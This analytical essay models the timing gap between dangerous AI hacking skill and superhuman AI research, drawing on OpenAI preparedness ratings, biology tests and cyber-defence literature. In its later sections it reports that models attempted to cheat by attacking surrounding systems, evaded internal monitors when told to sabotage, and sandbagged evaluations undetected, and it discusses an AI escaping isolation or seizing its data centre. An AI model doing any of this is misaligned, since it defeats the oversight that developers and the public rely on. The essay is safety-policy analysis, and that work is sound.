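Withholding practice at attacks seems to delay a model's hacking skill by months rather than years. That delay would be valuable if it meant that superhuman research skill arrived before hacking skill. Whether it can do so depends on how much skill each capability requires and how much of that skill comes from coding.

### A formula for the gap

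Suppose the time horizon for software work doubles every d months, and a model's horizon for another kind of work, such as carrying out attacks, is always a fixed fraction, k, of its software horizon. If k is 1, transfer is complete, and a model that can do 40-hour software jobs can also carry out 40-hour attacks. If k is 1/4, it can carry out only 10-hour attacks.

Each capability also has a threshold, H, the horizon at which hacking becomes dangerous or research becomes superhuman. The capability arrives when the software horizon reaches H/k. Writing C for cybersecurity and R for research, the gap in months is:

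gap = d × log₂[(H_C / k_C) / (H_R / k_R)]

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two arrivals, and multiplying by d converts that number to months. The result is negative if hacking comes first.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The software horizon doubles every 4.5 months, hacking becomes dangerous at 40 hours, research becomes superhuman at 640 hours, and transfer to both is complete. Going from 40 to 640 hours takes four doublings, so dangerous hacking arrives 18 months before superhuman research. If k is 1/4 for hacking, the software horizon has to reach 160 hours before hacking becomes dangerous. That leaves two doublings, which shortens the gap to 9 months.

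The table shows what happens with other invented values, keeping research at 640 hours with full transfer:

| Hacking threshold | k for hacking | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1 | −18 months |
| 40 hours | 1/4 | −9 months |
| 40 hours | 1/16 | 0 |
| 40 hours | 1/64 | +9 months |
| 2,560 hours | 1 | +9 months |

In this example, research comes before hacking only if less than a sixteenth of the software horizon carries over to hacking. Each halving of that fraction, k, adds 4.5 months to the gap, so a data filter that halved a model's hacking horizon would give its developer 4.5 more months.

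The type of attack matters as much as the transfer. Dean's threshold for an AI to seize control of its own well-defended data centre was about 3,000 hours, which, with full transfer, would put the capability 10 months after superhuman research. Dean's hours are for a team of five, so they are not strictly comparable. An AI might therefore be able to break into ordinary companies long before it became a superhuman researcher, but be able to take over its developer's best-protected computers only afterwards.

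The formula also assumes that hacking trails coding by a constant factor. If the hacking horizon instead doubles only a quarter as fast as the coding horizon, and both start at 10 hours, research reaches 640 hours after six doublings, or 27 months. Hacking needs only two doublings, but each takes 18 months, so it arrives after 36 months. That is 9 months after research, whereas a constant factor of 1/4 would put hacking 9 months before it. The evidence favours the constant factor, because AISI found that hacking horizons double almost as fast as software horizons.

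Research may require more than the ability to complete long software tasks. It may also require good judgement about what to study. If coding practice does little to improve that judgement, k is below 1 for research too. If k is 1/4 for research and coding skill transfers fully to hacking, hacking would be 27 months ahead of research.

### Faster research and the length of the gap

Automated AI research could shorten the doubling time. If a dangerous capability is still four doublings away when AI research becomes superhuman, it arrives 18 months later at 4.5 months per doubling. If automated research cuts the doubling time to 1.5 months, the capability arrives 6 months later.

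OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, treats a sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024 as a sign that AI research is fully automated. That speed-up would shorten an 18-month gap to less than 4 months.

A negative gap shrinks less because the superhuman researcher doesn't exist until the gap is over, though partial automation can still shorten it. For example, if doublings already took only 3 months, hacking would arrive 12 months before research instead of 18. But changing the doubling time d never changes which capability comes first. Faster research therefore uses up the extra time developers hope for, without removing the period when an AI can hack but isn't yet a superhuman researcher.

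### The order in OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI's framework rates models as High or Critical in several categories. These are the definitions for the two that matter most here:

| Level | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model makes it much easier to attack at scale, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
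| Critical | Without human help, the model can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits. Or, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets | The model is a superhuman research scientist. Or it makes a generation of progress take a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months in a row |

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. The model's system card rates it below High for AI self-improvement.

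That changed in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found was its first released model to reach High for self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Hacking thus reached High about nine months before self-improvement, and it has reached Critical while self-improvement has not.

The cybersecurity rating rests partly on tests against real software. OpenAI's experts told GPT-6 Astra to break into a browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some of its usual defences. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system test, the model went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so the rating depends on how much protection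 counts as "hardened".

The model was less impressive at research. It solved 78% of 41 problems from OpenAI's own experiments that had taken researchers hours or days, below the score that OpenAI associates with High. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents often needed help on longer tasks. A person had to step in at least once on more than half of the tasks that agents completed in four to eight hours.

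### Why the levels are not equally difficult

Reaching Critical in hacking before reaching it in self-improvement doesn't prove that hacking is ahead by any particular amount, because OpenAI sets the levels by the kind of risk, not by how hard the required task is. High means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of danger.

An AI could be Critical in cybersecurity by doing, without help, what elite human hackers already do. To be Critical in self-improvement, it must surpass the best human scientists or make the whole company's progress five times as fast. We expect most AIs to meet the cybersecurity standard first, even if they are equally good at hacking and research.

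The speed-up test also triggers late. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, points out that much progress could happen before the required "several months" had passed. If "several" means six, OpenAI would make 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting the condition. The critique also objects that OpenAI does not define a generation of progress or say how it would recognise a superhuman research scientist.

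The High levels are easier to compare, because both describe roughly what competent professionals can do. The nine-month difference between them is therefore better evidence that hacking came first. This evidence is still rough, since OpenAI sometimes takes the precaution of treating a model as High before it is sure.

OpenAI's plans suggest the same order. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, considers models already superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. If the automated researcher arrives on that date, it will come 18 months after the Critical rating for hacking, which matches the invented example only by coincidence.

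### Persuasion, biology and robotics

Hacking is software work, so it is easy to argue that it comes bundled with superhuman coding skill. Someone who expects research to come first can reply that persuasion, biology and robotics are not software work, so there could still be a gap before those dangers arrive.

Biology provides the best evidence for this reply. OpenAI tests whether models can predict the results of unpublished or withheld experiments, an ability that could help someone design a new biological threat. In the table, higher scores are better, and the last column shows the provisional score at which OpenAI would suspect a Critical capability:

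| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells three bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The number of FrontierCyber hacking challenges solved more than doubled between the same two models, but whatever made GPT-6 Astra so much better at hacking did little to improve these predictions. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra rose to High in self-improvement, while its biology rating stayed at High. Mowshowitz describes its progress on the Critical-level biology tests as small, but worries that the model may have recognised the tests and deliberately done badly.

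An ability can arrive early even if it doesn't come from coding. OpenAI already treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, meaning that it might help a novice make a known biological weapon. The model scored 56% on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, while a score of about 31% would put a human expert in the top fifth. That skill probably comes from broad scientific knowledge, and it arrived before a High level of self-improvement.

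Some biology research is software work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked models to rebuild biological AI tools from published papers. GPT-6 Astra's versions reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Coding skill may therefore speed up the computer work in a weapons project much more than the laboratory work.

There is much less evidence about persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a Critical level for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. The company has since dropped persuasion from the framework, and the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises that decision.

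Coding practice seems unlikely to make a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act against their interests, because a computer can't check whether someone has changed their mind as easily as it can test a program. Models are already useful for some kinds of deception, though. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing emails written by AI, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a post from the Washington think tank CSIS. Getting someone to click a link is still far easier than that level of persuasion.

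Robotics capabilities are partly bundled with coding skill. Kahn reports Pachocki's warning that models increasingly direct robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories. A model that can program or hack may be able to control existing robots, but building better robots, or many more of them, also takes materials, factories and physical trials.

Faster AI research would not speed up that physical work by the same factor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without any speedup a danger would arrive 27 months after superhuman research, and that 12 of those months are laboratory or factory work that can't go faster. If everything else becomes three times as fast, the danger arrives after 17 months (12 + 15/3), instead of the 9 it would take if all the work sped up.

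The research-first view may therefore be right about advanced biology and robotics, but an AI that can break into most companies doesn't fit the AI-research-first profile. Even if dangerous capabilities in biology and robotics arrive much later, that gap doesn't give a developer time to prepare for hacking capabilities the AI already has.

### Whether defenders cancel out the danger

Another reply is that hacking skill gives an AI little power if defenders have the same skill. In the formula, better defences raise the hacking threshold. To cancel the 18-month lead in the example, they would have to make the easiest dangerous attack take 16 times as long, 640 hours instead of 40.

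Developers can give defenders a head start. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme loosens GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity safeguards for approved defenders. When OpenAI tested requests for exploits that demonstrate a flaw, the model completed 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders can use these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first.

CSIS gives a further reason for optimism. An exploit that combines several flaws gives defenders a chance to notice or stop it at each step. An organisation can divide its network and limit what each account can do, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. This advice still seems sound, although the Astra models got through such barriers in AISI's Zero Energy network with nobody watching.

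CSIS also argued that AI was mainly making existing kinds of attack faster and cheaper, and that fully autonomous attacks remained largely aspirational. It wrote this in 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion and GPT-6 Astra, both of which weaken the claim about autonomy. Its distinction between what laboratories can do and what criminals use still matters.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief from another think tank, is more pessimistic. It argues that defenders cannot keep pace because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an exploit works, but a full defence requires the software's maker to write a patch and the owner of every affected machine to install it.

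Installing patches can be very slow. IAPS cites a survey of industrial organisations in which only 15% installed them at least once a month. It also reports that the average time between the announcement of a flaw and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. (This average covers only flaws that attackers went on to use.)

Suppose an AI writes a perfect patch the moment a flaw becomes public, but a water company installs patches only once a quarter. On average, the flaw stays open for about 45 days, while attackers need less than a day to exploit it. A better AI for finding flaws would not help unless the company could also install patches sooner.

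A head start helps some defenders more than others. IAPS put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. That may be long enough for a large software company to search its own products for vulnerabilities, but not for every hospital to replace old equipment. IAPS also noted that Project Glasswing appeared to leave out the main manufacturers of industrial controls.

In the long run, AI might favour defenders by finding flaws before software goes on sale, so customers never need a patch. IAPS also expects automated penetration testing to help organisations that can't afford human testers. But these benefits will take time to spread, and old software will still be in use.

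Companies differ on whether their thresholds account for defenders' progress. According to a comparison by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, one of Meta's thresholds requires an AI to exploit critical zero-days before defenders can find and fix them. Faster patching could therefore delay when a model reaches that threshold. OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold doesn't mention how quickly defenders respond.

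Defense is harder for a developer if the attacker might be its own newest model. The developer's most skilled defender may be another copy of that model, which could share the original's faults. An older model would be less skilled than the attacker.

### Whether research skill still matters most

Even if hacking comes first, one could argue that research skill matters more because it can improve every other ability. This is Bostrom's "indirect reach", and bundling doesn't refute it. A superhuman hacker that was bad at research could do enormous damage, but it could not build its own successor.

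Early hacking skill changes the conditions under which a company automates its research. The company would be giving the access that research requires to a system already good at breaking through restrictions. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model with High hacking ability that could also act alone for long periods might get around isolation and monitoring. The company could then lose its ability to track and reduce all other risks. Outsiders with good hacking models could also try to steal the AI system doing the research.

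Hacking skill can also delay research. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Its framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A long halt would postpone superhuman research and make the gap more negative, but it could give people useful extra time to build protections.

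Kahn reports that Pachocki sees the need for defensive systems as the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly. An AI researcher might design better monitoring or more secure software. But if hacking skill arrives first, the company has to control the early versions without those improvements.

### What developers would have to do differently

A developer could no longer argue that its AI is safe because the AI can only do research. It would have to show that its controls can contain a skilled hacker or that the AI will not try to break them, and either is harder to show than a lack of hacking skill.

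OpenAI has some evidence about what its models try to do. It gave them very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told the model to carry out sabotage, so a good record in tests is not enough on its own.

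Developers would also have to improve their security earlier. Dean estimated that it would take about 12 months of top-priority work, with government support, to go from security that stops criminal groups and insiders to security that stops the most capable states. With a gap of +18 months, a developer could start when research became superhuman and finish six months before hacking became dangerous. With a gap of −9 months, it would have to start 21 months before superhuman research, and with −18 months, 30 months before. If faster research reduced the +18-month gap to 6 months, the developer would also have to start before research became superhuman.

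Safeguards that begin when a model goes on sale are also too late. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, began during an internal test. OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of its Astra models, isolates them more strictly and monitors them whenever they use tools. It also requires new models to pass behavioural tests before employees can use them widely as coding agents.

Hacking tests may give the earliest warning, because a computer can check an exploit immediately, while it takes months to measure whether research has sped up. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described large advances in both coding and hacking in the then-unreleased Astra. On 7 August, days after seeing the results, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It released the model less than four weeks later. Testing repeatedly during training could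 give more notice.

A sudden rise in exploit scores would be a good reason to test research skill as well. GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical for hacking about two and a half months before GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement, though one example can't establish a reliable interval. A low hacking score is less informative about research skill, since Claude Opus 5 lagged well behind Mythos 5 at exploits but not at AI research. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to, so a low score might not even reflect the model's hacking skill.
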